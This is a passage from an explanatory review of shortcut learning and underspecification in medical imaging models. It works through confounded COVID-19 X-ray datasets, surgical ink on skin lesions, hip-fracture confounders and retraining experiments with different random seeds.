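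Another approach is to train a second model to predict the hospital or scanner from the same images, as Zech and colleagues did with great success. This shows that the images contain the information, but not that the diagnostic model uses it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes a narrower version that uses "detective" networks, each of which responds to one technical property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate COVID-19 X-rays from the others, that property is a possible shortcut, but the method can't test properties for which no one has built a detective. The sharpness and contrast detectives could each separate the X-rays in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not those in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

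### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020 many teams announced models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Several teams had taken all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt this arrangement. Their positive images came from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites. The negatives were 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. They built a second dataset that looked much safer, with both positives and negatives from the Valencia region of Spain. It combined 96,270 negatives from one hospital with 1,596 positives taken at several hospitals in a different period.

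DeGrave and colleagues trained a standard network five times on each dataset, with a new random split each time. The networks trained on the first dataset had an average AUC of 0.992 on test images from that dataset and 0.76 on the Spanish images. Those trained on the Spanish images averaged 0.995 on Spanish test images and 0.70 on the first dataset. The networks lost about half of their above-chance performance in the first case and more than half in the second, so taking all the Spanish images from one region had not prevented the drop.

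The researchers checked two other explanations. One was that a complex network might be more prone to learning shortcuts, but simpler networks had AUCs of only 0.49 to 0.70 on the other dataset. The other was that the labels differed. X-rays in publications usually show visible disease, while the Spanish positives came from patients with a positive laboratory test, whose lungs may look normal. When the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, the AUC on the first dataset was 0.74 instead of 0.70, which is less than the usual variation between runs.

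The heatmaps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked corner tokens, the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, and arrows that appeared only in the GitHub-COVID images. The generative networks made the lungs more opaque when they turned a negative image into a positive one, as a radiologist would expect, but they often changed the tokens and borders too. The diagnostic networks usually assigned the altered images to the new class. That result alone doesn't show whether they relied on signs of disease or on shortcuts, because both had changed.

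The researchers swapped the tokens by hand between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. For the positive image it fell only from over 99.9% to about 99%, so other features were enough to keep the prediction positive. The shoulders tended to sit higher in the positive images, and moving them to the top corners of a negative X-ray raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 119. Each of these changes was larger than nearly all of those produced by 1,000 random patches of the same size. Because these results come from single images, they show how strongly a token can affect a prediction but not how many diagnoses depend on one.

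DeGrave and colleagues also warned that a good score at another hospital may come partly from shortcuts that work in both places. For example, networks can recognise a patient's sex on X-rays from a new hospital, and could use it to predict COVID-19 there if more men than women had the disease. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease.

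That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, because a network that can recognise a feature may not use it for diagnosis. Another of their examples was the direction of the X-ray beam, which entered from the front in 58% of the Spanish positives and 5% of the Spanish negatives, but in 26% of the GitHub-COVID images and 40% of the American ones. A model that had learned from the Spanish images to associate this view with COVID-19 would have made more errors on the first dataset, so its score there would have understated how well it recognised the disease.

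DeGrave said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that one published recipe could yield "a whole range of models" because training is partly random. The scores are consistent with this, as the AUC varied about 7 to 17 times as much between runs on the other dataset as on data from the same source as the training data. But these figures can't show how much the random seed mattered, because each run also divided the data differently and scores close to 1 have little room to vary.

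### Ink around skin lesions

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether the ink affected a melanoma classifier trained on more than 120,000 close-up photographs and already approved as a medical device in Europe. They used photographs of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, each with and without ink, and also cropped the images to remove the ink.

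| | Harmless moles flagged | Melanomas flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 17 of 107 | 22 of 23 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 58 of 107 | 23 of 23 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 3 of 107 | 23 of 23 | 0.993 |

Because the moles were the same, the ink must have caused the extra false alarms. The AUC fell much less than the specificity because ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas alike, which pushed many moles over the fixed threshold but left the ranking largely intact. Cropped images gave better results than even the photographs without ink. Perhaps something else in the surrounding skin had been misleading the classifier, or perhaps the classifier worked better when the lesion filled the frame.

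Winkler and colleagues suggested that the classifier came to rely on ink because melanomas in the training photographs had ink around them more often than harmless moles did, but they presented this only as a possibility. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (2025) describes an opposite and more dangerous shortcut. In some collections, sticking plasters appear mostly next to harmless lesions, so a model can learn to treat a plaster as a sign that a lesion is harmless and miss a cancer beside it.

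### Hip fractures and hospital routine

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, used matching to examine a model they had built. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays taken at Mount Sinai between 2008 and 2016, 3% of which showed a fracture. For each X-ray, they also had five facts about the patient, such as age and whether the patient had recently fallen, and 14 about hospital routine, such as the scanner used and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

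They could predict each of these variables from the X-ray better than chance, with an AUC of 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.79 for priority and 0.78 for fracture. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) cites this study as showing that the scanner predicted fractures perfectly, but the perfect score was for recognising the scanner. The facts about hospital routine alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image brought no improvement.

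The researchers then tested the image model on sets of about 410 X-rays, half of them with fractures. In each successive set, they matched the X-rays without fractures more closely to those with fractures.

| Matched on | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient variables | 0.67 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model was no better than guessing (the 95% interval ran from 0.46 to 0.58). An audit that matched only on age and sex, the two most obvious variables, would have found nothing wrong.

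The same team repeated the test on a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues built in Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99 after matching. The team had fewer variables for this test, so it could have missed some reliance on hospital routine, but a model with that AUC could have relied on it only slightly. Gale and colleagues had about twice as many training images, and a larger share of them showed fractures. They also cropped each image to the hip joint and kept it at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels.

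The Mount Sinai model used images of 299 × 299 pixels, and Badgeley and colleagues then condensed each image to ten numbers that captured as much as possible of the variation between X-rays. Most of that variation came from the scanner. A thin fracture line changes very little of an X-ray, so this procedure probably discarded much of the evidence of fracture and kept the evidence of which scanner took the image. The researchers had deliberately simplified the model so they could compare many models quickly, so its complete failure is a poor guide to how carefully built models behave.

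### An audit that varied the shortcut

*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (2026) reports an audit of deep learning models for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. The models used photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue gives off. The suspected shortcut was the trace each imaging device leaves in its pictures, and the audit controlled the strength of this shortcut in both the training and the test data.

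The researchers measured the link between device and disease with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when there is no link and 1 or −1 when the device predicts the disease perfectly. If half the patients are ill and each device scans half of all patients, a value of 0.5 or −0.5 means that 75% of one device's patients are ill and 25% of the other's. They trained classifiers on data with values from −1 to 1 and tested them across the same range.

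A classifier trained with a link of −0.5 did well only when the test data had the same link or a stronger one in the same direction. Its AUC dropped sharply as the link weakened or reversed. It also tended to classify patients as ill if their scans came from one device. A classifier trained with no link performed about equally well on every test set.

Zech and colleagues also varied the link in their engineered pneumonia training sets, but they had only one small outside test set. Here the tests cover the whole range of link strengths, and a classifier trained without the link serves as a control. Its results show that the test sets with a weak or reversed link were not simply harder.

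### When a model could have ignored the shortcut

These audits show that models used shortcuts, but they don't show whether a model could have done equally well at home without them. That depends on how much the signs of disease reveal about the label. Let s be those signs, c the cue and y the label. Ignoring the cue costs nothing if

P(y | s, c) = P(y | s)

This condition means that the cue adds no information about the label once the signs are known. If the cue does add information, the best model of the home data has to use it, and that model's failure elsewhere is structural.

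Suppose half of all lesions with a certain appearance are melanomas. Doctors put ink around half of these lesions, and 70% of the marked ones but only 30% of the unmarked ones turn out to be melanomas. A model that ignores the ink does best by giving every lesion a 50% probability of melanoma, for an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69. A model that uses the ink can predict 70% for marked lesions and 30% for unmarked ones, which lowers the average loss to 0.61. Training therefore favours using the ink. The ink would not lower the loss if appearance alone determined every diagnosis.

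D'Amour and colleagues treat the ink marks as a structural failure because a doctor who marks a lesion may know things that the photograph leaves out, such as how quickly it has grown. The argument is sound, but the audit doesn't establish that it applies to this classifier. Nobody has shown that ink was more common around melanomas in the training data, and the AUC of 0.993 on cropped images suggests that for these 130 lesions the photograph was nearly enough to classify them. The test included only 23 melanomas, so this may not hold for harder cases.

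Such cues can come from a scanner, a sticking plaster or the way someone assembled a dataset, as well as from doctors' judgement. Using them will improve a model's score on data from its training source whenever the signs of disease leave some doubt. The pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues remain the clearest structural example. The photoacoustic classifiers are another if the scans leave some patients' diagnoses uncertain, which is likely, though the drop in AUC alone doesn't prove it.

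The COVID-19 models are probably structural failures as well. Some infected patients have X-rays that look normal. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* describes 38 X-rays from patients with positive laboratory tests that the original radiologist had read as normal. The negative images also included thousands of cases of other kinds of pneumonia, which can resemble COVID-19. A model that looked only at the lungs would have made mistakes on such images that a model recognising the source would have avoided. This isn't quite settled, because a network may detect signs that people miss. The model in the triage study flagged 17 of the 38, although it could have used a shortcut to do so. The type of failure is harder to determine for the positives from scientific publications, since most of them probably showed clear disease.

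For hip fracture, by contrast, the Adelaide model shows that an X-ray usually contains enough information to find the fracture, so the Mount Sinai model's shortcuts were largely avoidable. A model that recognised the fractures themselves would probably have scored well above 0.78 on the home test, so the shortcuts were not an example of underspecification. The low resolution and the ten-number summary probably kept training from producing such a model. Some fractures don't show on an X-ray at all, so even a much better model might have gained a little from using information about hospital routine.

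Underspecification can explain a failure only if the same training process could also have produced a model that ignores the shortcut and scores about as well on test data from the same source as the training data. The scores don't have to be identical. On a test of 2,000 such images, an accuracy of 95% varies by about half a percentage point by chance, so a shortcut that adds a fifth of a point would usually go unnoticed.

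The origin of the labels roughly indicates where to expect this. A laboratory test for COVID-19 measures something that the X-ray may not show. At Mount Sinai, the fracture labels came from the notes of radiologists who had several images and other information about the patient. In diabetic retinopathy, by contrast, graders assign the label by looking at the photographs, so apart from disagreements between graders, the photographs contain nearly everything a model needs. A retinal model should therefore lose little accuracy on data from its training hospitals by ignoring the type of camera. If it still fails on a new camera, underspecification becomes a more plausible explanation.

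## The underspecification account, worked through in simple models

D'Amour and colleagues argue that ordinary training may produce a model that relies on a cue even when a model that doesn't use it could score just as well on data from the setting where it was trained. A few examples small enough to work out by hand show how the argument works and where it stops applying.

### The near-optimal set

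A training pipeline, as D'Amour and colleagues define it, is the full procedure that developers follow to train and validate a model. It starts from labelled cases drawn from a distribution P, here the home hospital's patients, and ends with one predictor f from a class F, such as all possible settings of the weights in a particular neural network. The risk of f is its average penalty over all patients of that kind, including those whom the developers never saw:

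R(f) = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over P

The home test estimates R(f). The near-optimal set contains every predictor whose risk is within a small tolerance ε of the lowest risk that any model in F can reach:

F* = {f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε}

The tolerance is there because a finite test can't separate models that differ only slightly, and most developers wouldn't care if it could.

A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of this set. That is harmless as long as the model is used only at home, where all the members do about equally well on average. It becomes a problem if they behave differently on other patients. Since the pipeline compares models only by their home risk, it has no basis for preferring one member, and which one it returns depends on details that nobody chose for a medical reason. D'Amour and Heller list the random seed, the order of the data and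 even the hardware as examples.

More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. Ten times as many photographs from the same clinics would give a more precise estimate of each model's risk, but two models with the same true risk would still tie.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, as in the pneumonia experiment with unbalanced hospitals. If a failure is structural, retraining with the same pipeline should produce models with the same defect, because training pushes all of them towards the same best model. If the pipeline is underspecified, the retrained models should perform differently on data from elsewhere, even when they score equally well on data like their training data.

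### Two cues that always agree

Suppose a model has to estimate the severity of a disease, y, from an image with two measurable features. One is a disease sign x₁, which always equals y. The other is a scanner mark x₂. At the home hospital, through some accident of how patients reach the scanners, x₂ always equals x₁. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1. The model is a weighted sum:

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

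The penalty is the squared error. Because the mark equals the sign at home, f is simply (w₁ + w₂)x₁, and the home risk is:

R = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 gives perfect predictions on data from the training hospital. The best models therefore form a line, which includes one that uses only the disease sign (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0) and one that uses only the scanner mark (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1).

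Gradient descent is the usual name for the training method that nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Here the slope of the risk is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1) for w₁ and exactly the same for w₂. Each step therefore adds the same amount to both weights, and the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. Training stops when the weights add up to 1. If they started at a and b, they end at:

w₁ = (1 + a − b)/2 and w₂ = (1 − a + b)/2

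At a new hospital where the mark is unrelated to the disease but still has mean 0 and variance 1, the model's error on each patient is w₂(x₂ − x₁), because w₁ − 1 = −w₂. The average squared error is therefore 2w₂².

| Starting weights | Final weights | Home error | Error at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 2 |

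Predicting the average severity for every patient, without looking at the image, would give an error of 1. The model that relies entirely on the mark has twice that error, despite its perfect home score.

The same argument holds with more than two cues. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) states the general rule for linear models with more weights than the data can determine. If training in very small steps reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one closest to the starting weights. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) shows that someone who already knew which solution they wanted could choose starting weights that lead to it. The rule doesn't apply exactly to image classifiers. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) identifies a fundamental difference between linear models and networks of ReLU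 units, a very common component of neural networks.

I chose the starting weights in the table to make the differences large.

Real pipelines usually start from small random weights. If each weight starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, then w₂ ends between 0.36 and 0.64 in 95% of runs, and the error at the new hospital lies between 0.26 and 0.82. All these models have no error at the training hospital, but at the new one the worst have about three times the error of the best. All of them rely heavily on the mark. A team could retrain this model thousands of times without getting w₂ = 0, even though that solution is in the near-optimal set.

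This makes it harder to tell the two kinds of failure apart by retraining. If the standard deviation were 0.01 instead of 0.1, nearly all the errors would fall between 0.47 and 0.53. The models would share almost the same defect, so the failure would look structural even though a perfect model was available. A spread between random seeds is therefore good evidence of underspecification, but a lack of spread is only weak evidence against it, because the training method may produce models from the same part of the set every time.

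Developers can remove the spread between runs without fixing the error at the new hospital. Many pipelines add a small penalty on the squares of the weights. In this example, the point on the line with the smallest penalty is w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, so every run would end at practically the same model, with an error of about 0.5 at the new hospital.

Two cues in real data rarely agree perfectly. Let the mark equal the sign plus a little random variation, with variance 0.01. The home risk becomes:

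R = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + 0.01w₂²

The single best model is now the one that ignores the mark, but the model that relies only on the mark has a home error of just 0.01. Gradient descent also corrects the balance between the weights about 400 times more slowly than it corrects their sum. Developers who stop training once the home score levels off would therefore stop long before the balance had settled, and their model would again depend on its starting weights.

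### When the mark carries extra information

A small change makes the failure structural. Suppose that part of the disease doesn't show in the image, so that severity is y = x₁ + 0.5u. Here u is something the doctor knows from the patient's history, with mean 0 and variance 1, and it has no relation to x₁. Doctors send the patients who worry them to one particular scanner, so at home the mark x₂ equals u. The home risk is now:

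R = (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 0.5)²

Only the weights 1 and 0.5 bring this error to zero, and gradient descent reaches them from any starting point. At a hospital where the mark has no relation to the patient's history, the resulting model has an error of 0.5. A model that ignored the mark would have an error of 0.25 at both hospitals, so the developers would have rejected it in favour of the one with zero error at the home hospital.

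As in the pneumonia experiment, the developers would have to change the data, here by randomly assigning patients to scanners, or accept a lower home score. A real model uses far more than two features, so it can be both structurally flawed and underspecified, with some weights the same in every run and others varying with the seed.

### Two epidemics with the same beginning

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a standard model of an epidemic, which has only two numbers to learn. The transmission rate β is how many people an infected person infects per day while everyone else is still susceptible, and D is how many days an infected person stays infectious. If s is the susceptible share of the population and i the infected share, they change as follows:

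ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − i/D

At the beginning almost everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and a transmission rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days gives 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. In a city of a million people with ten initial infections, both versions predict roughly 545 infected people on day 20, and their predictions differ by about three people. A test on a random sample of those 20 days would score them about equally.

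The forecasts separate as people recover and become immune. Infections peak when each infected person infects, on average, one other, which happens when s has dropped to 1/(βD). Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives the share of the population infected at the peak, with R₀ standing for βD:

peak = 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀

About 30% of the population is infected at the peak for the longer illness, where R₀ is 3, compared with about 4.5% for the shorter one, where R₀ is 1.4. A health service that planned its hospital beds from the wrong version would misjudge the number it needed by a factor of more than six.

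The early case counts determine only the difference β − 1/D, much as the home data in the scanner example determined only the sum w₁ + w₂. The peak depends on the product βD, which the early counts do not determine. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the epidemic model by gradient descent, the peak it forecast depended partly on the starting value for the infectious period, D. Doctors could estimate D by following some patients to see how long they remain infectious, but fitting the early case counts more carefully would not provide that information.

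*Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) extends the point to time-series models more generally, which can be equally accurate and still forecast different trajectories.

### Networks with random hidden units

A neural network often has more weights than training examples, which leaves a great deal of room for ties. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network called a random-feature model:

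f(x) = τ₁σ(w₁·x) + τ₂σ(w₂·x) + … + τ_Nσ(w_N·x)

Each term is one hidden unit. It takes a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x, where w is now a list of weights, and passes the result through a fixed curve σ. The inner weights w keep their random starting values and training adjusts only the outer weights τ, whereas in an ordinary network it adjusts all the weights. This restriction keeps the mathematics manageable. With enough hidden units, the model can fit every training example exactly, whatever the inner weights are.

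The researchers studied what happens when the numbers of inputs, examples and hidden units all become large together. In that case, models whose inner weights are drawn with different random seeds have almost the same risk on unshifted data. The researchers then shifted the average of the inputs in a direction chosen to raise one particular model's risk. That model's risk rose roughly threefold, while models from other seeds did better on the same shifted data.

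The calculation shows that models can perform equally well on data like their training data but very differently on other data, even when only the random draw varies. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The researchers designed the shift to exploit one model's weakness, whereas hospitals don't choose cameras to do that. With thousands of inputs, a shift in a random direction would rarely match any one model's weakness so closely.

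Large differences can also appear without a designed shift. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six speech-recognition models that differed only in their random seed. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the collection used for training, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate collection. The model with the best held-out score did worst on Common Voice. All six began from the same weights, so the differences came from the order of the data and from dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. Choosing the model with the best held-out score can therefore mean choosing the worst one for a different collection, though six runs are too few to establish that good held-out scores generally go with bad scores elsewhere.

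The same randomness weakens claims that one model is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that 86% of medical-imaging papers on classification had more than a 5% chance of claiming an improvement that wasn't real. That estimate ignored variation between seeds. Including this variation means that a team needs more evidence to claim its model is better.

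### A thousand scores for eye pressure

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 such scores for pressure inside the eye, a risk factor for glaucoma, using data from British participants in UK Biobank, a large collection of genetic and health records.

Variants that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. If one of them affects eye pressure, its neighbours predict eye pressure nearly as well, so a score needs only one variant from each such cluster. The British data give little reason to prefer one neighbour over another, and the researchers produced different scores by varying the choice. In people with other ancestry, the clusters can break up differently, and a variant that nearly always accompanied the important one in the British data may often appear without it. It then becomes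 a poor predictor, like the scanner mark at the new hospital.

The researchers tested every score on British participants and on a group the paper labels "non-British". The scores' performance in the two groups had a correlation of only 0.135, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Picking the score that worked best for British participants would therefore be only slightly better for the other group than picking one at random.

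A low correlation is partly to be expected if the scores perform almost equally well on British participants, because much of the remaining difference is then noise, which can't predict differences in another group. This doesn't undermine the result, because the claim is that British performance gives developers little basis for choosing among the scores. The correlation doesn't show how much worse the scores perform on average in the second group. Some of any average loss could be structural. For example, a variant that matters in one population may be rare in the other, and choosing better among neighbouring variants would not recover that loss.

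### From the Rashomon effect to underspecification

Statisticians knew long before 2020 that very different models can fit the same data. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He described training a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and finding 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He was concerned about explanation, because if equally accurate models differ on which variables matter, a scientist has no good reason to trust any one model's account.

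Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, shifted attention to the people affected by predictive multiplicity, in which models with nearly the same accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same person. In COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for more than 17% of people, and predictions for 44% of people varied among the near-best models. The effect was smaller in the medical datasets that *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) examined. Switching between near-best models changed the predicted risk by at least 20 percentage points for up to 3.6% of cases in a mammography dataset and 1.2% in a sleep apnea dataset.

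Marx and colleagues also proved a limit on such conflicts. When two yes-or-no models disagree about a patient, one of them must be wrong, so the disagreements can't outnumber the errors of both models combined. If the best model has an error rate of R and its competitor is at most ε worse, then:

share of conflicting predictions ≤ 2R + ε

Two retinal models that are each right on 95% of photographs from their home hospital can disagree on at most 10% of them. At a new hospital their error rates are unknown, so the home results don't limit how often they could disagree there.

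*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) uses this difference to separate the terms. The Rashomon effect and predictive multiplicity concern home data, while underspecification concerns models that do equally well at home but behave differently on data from elsewhere. The paper concludes that developers can't use home scores to choose the model that will work best elsewhere without further assumptions about the task.

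Breiman suggested averaging many good models. In the scanner example, averaging the model that uses only the sign with the one that uses only the mark gives an error of 0.5 at the new hospital. Choosing one of the two at random would give an average error of 1.0, while the better model has an error of 0. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, reports the same pattern in real systems. Averaging often helped, but where models varied widely on data unlike the home test, the average could do worse than the best single model. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) adds that many different averages may fit the data equally well, in which case the original ambiguity remains.

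D'Amour wrote that he realised only after finishing the 2020 study that Breiman had already run a small version of its main experiment. The newer work applied the idea to systems close to those in use, including models for retinal photographs, skin conditions and kidney injury. The researchers trained several copies of each model, usually changing only the random seed, and checked that the copies tied on the home test. They then gave them stress tests, which evaluate behaviour that the home test doesn't measure, such as accuracy on images from an unfamiliar camera. The copies' results varied substantially more on these than on the home test, sometimes ten times as much. Changing the seed covers only part of the near-optimal set, so the full range of behaviour that each pipeline allowed could have been wider.

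## Experiments that retrain the same clinical model with different random seeds

D'Amour and colleagues retrained a retinal classifier, a skin classifier and a model that predicts kidney injury. Other teams have retrained models for X-rays, ultrasound and tissue samples, but few tested the copies at another hospital.

### How the experiment works

Researchers train several copies of the same model that differ only in something with no medical meaning, usually the random seed and sometimes a small component of the network. Once the copies score about the same on test data from the same source as the training data, researchers stress-test them. They may use data from a new device, break the results down by patient group, or edit the records in a way that shouldn't affect the diagnosis.

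The check on home scores matters because some copies may be worse models overall. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* (2026) describes a model that detects the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Five seeds produced home AUCs between 0.916 and 0.961. If those five copies also differed at another clinic, underspecification wouldn't be needed to explain the difference, because their home scores already differed.

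When the copies score equally well on the home test, the spread in their stress-test scores can still be trivial or due to chance. D'Amour and colleagues therefore compare that spread with either the spread on the home test or the difference between competing designs. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit*, a 2026 study of software that outlines brain tumours, shows why the second comparison is useful. On scans from Africa, it compared two systems, one of which uses a detector to locate the tumour first. For the tumour core, changing only the detector's seed affected results as much as changing systems did, but for the whole tumour, the seed mattered far less than the choice of system.

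The experiments also test whether the home score predicts the stress-test score. If the copies that do slightly better at home also do better elsewhere, developers could pick the best one at home. Checking this takes many copies, and the clinical experiments used only 10 or 15. With ten, even a true correlation of 0.5 would usually go undetected.

The remaining question is whether the copies process the images differently. Each copy gets a few images wrong that the others get right, and these chance differences don't average out on a small test set. The copies' scores will therefore vary somewhat even if all the copies are equally good.

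### Ten retinal models and an unfamiliar camera

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of the retinal classifier, which resembled the one that Krause and colleagues built. All ten started from the same ImageNet weights and differed only in the random starting values used in fine-tuning. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth type.

The ten copies' AUCs varied more on images from the new camera than on the standard test set. But there were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so if the two sets contain a similar mix of cases, chance alone would make the spread about 3.6 times as wide on the new camera's images.

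The researchers tested whether sample size could explain the difference and obtained a one-sided p-value of 0.007. If the true spread were the same on both sets, a result this strong would occur less than 1% of the time. This is good evidence, but it may be weaker than it looks because a small test set also raises the expected standard deviation. As the paper describes it, the test compares the two raw standard deviations and allows for the uncertainty in each, but doesn't correct for that increase.

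Two of the copies had almost identical calibration curves for each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the fifth, which was new. At the same threshold, a clinic with the new camera would refer different numbers of patients depending on which copy it received. But ten copies make 45 possible pairs, and if the researchers chose this pair because it looked striking, a typical pair would differ less.

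The experiment doesn't show that the new camera made the models much worse. Its graph plots how far each copy's performance was from the average of the ten, so it wouldn't show a drop common to all of them.

### Ten skin models and four skin types

For the skin classifier, D'Amour and colleagues again trained ten copies starting from ImageNet weights. For the stress test, they divided the test photographs by skin type instead of using data from a new hospital. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (the palest) to VI (the darkest), and measured how often each copy's top-ranked diagnosis was correct within each type.

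The copies' accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. To test whether the small size of those groups could explain this, the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels among the photographs many times. Each shuffle turns a group into a random selection of the same number of photographs, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that produce at least as much variation as the real group.

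| Skin type | Photographs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stands out, and the evidence for it is weak. If there were no real effects, four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory, which seems right.

Still, the possibility is worth testing properly because it affects fairness audits. A team that checks one copy of the model for differences between skin types might find no problem, while another team might find one in a different copy from the same pipeline. Each result would be correct for the copy tested but would show little about the pipeline.

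### Fifteen kidney models and the hospital's timetable

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, and doctors diagnose it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The model in this experiment processes a patient's record in six-hour steps and estimates the risk of kidney injury over the next 48 hours. Its data came from 703,782 patients treated by the US Department of Veterans Affairs between 2011 and 2015.

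Hospitals usually measure creatinine in the morning as part of a large routine blood panel. When doctors are worried about a patient, they order extra tests at other times, often in a smaller panel. The time of a creatinine test and the other tests run with it are therefore clues to how ill the staff think the patient is. Another hospital may schedule its blood tests differently, so a model that relies on these clues could fail there even if kidney disease looks the same.

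D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 copies of the model, using five seeds for each of three versions of the network's basic unit. They scored each copy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of alarms are correct as the model catches more cases. Adjusted for how common kidney injury is, the scores on the home data ranged from 34.59 to 36.61 on a scale of 0 to 100.

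They then made two altered versions of the test records. The first shifted each patient's whole record by a fixed number of hours, so that, for example, morning tests appeared to happen at night. The second made the same shift and also deleted all blood results outside the small panel of seven measurements. The copies did worse on both versions and their scores varied more from copy to copy, especially on the second.

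Part of that spread could come from the three versions of the unit, so the researchers also compared two copies that used the same version and differed only in seed. One was far more sensitive to the changes than the other, so the seed alone affected how much a copy relied on the timetable. Both copies changed some of their yes-or-no decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

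This is the most convincing of the three clinical cases because it starts with a plausible shortcut and shows that copies of the model use it to different degrees. It is also the most artificial, because nobody tested these models at a hospital with a different timetable. Deleting blood results removes real information about the patient as well as the shortcut, so even a model that ignored the shortcut would lose some accuracy.

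### Copies that agree on average and disagree about patients

Retraining a model can change its diagnoses of individual patients, even at the hospital that supplied its training data. In *Individual predictions matter*, Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) retrained CheXNet, a chest X-ray classifier, 50 times. They used the same starting weights each time and changed only the order of the training images.

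On 22,433 test X-rays, the AUC for pneumonia averaged 0.760, and nearly all the copies fell within a range 0.023 wide. For fluid around the lungs, the range was only 0.004 wide. Individual predictions were much less stable. The researchers used each of the 50 copies to rank all the X-rays by predicted risk for each of the 14 findings. On average, an X-ray's highest and lowest ranks were 43 percentile points apart. One patient's predicted risk of pneumonia ranged from the 48th percentile to the top 5%.

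These are the extremes of 50 runs, so two copies picked at random would usually differ by much less. The AUC can still stay stable because retraining with a new seed puts some pairs of patients in the wrong order and corrects about as many others.

Averaging the predictions of ten copies reduced the variation by nearly 70%. If the copies' deviations were independent, the variation should fall by a factor of √10, or 68%, so the seeds seem to have added nearly pure noise around a common prediction. Averaging reduces that noise but doesn't correct errors in the common prediction.

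In a much larger study, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image, including abdominal CT scans, breast ultrasound and chest X-rays. The main experiment used four network designs and 50 seeds for each combination of design and dataset. Across seeds, only the starting weights of the last layer changed.

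All but two of those 1,000 networks were statistically tied with the best copy in their group. Yet the share of images on which the 50 copies didn't all make the same prediction ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound. This is a strict measure, because an image counts as unstable if even one copy's prediction differs from the rest.

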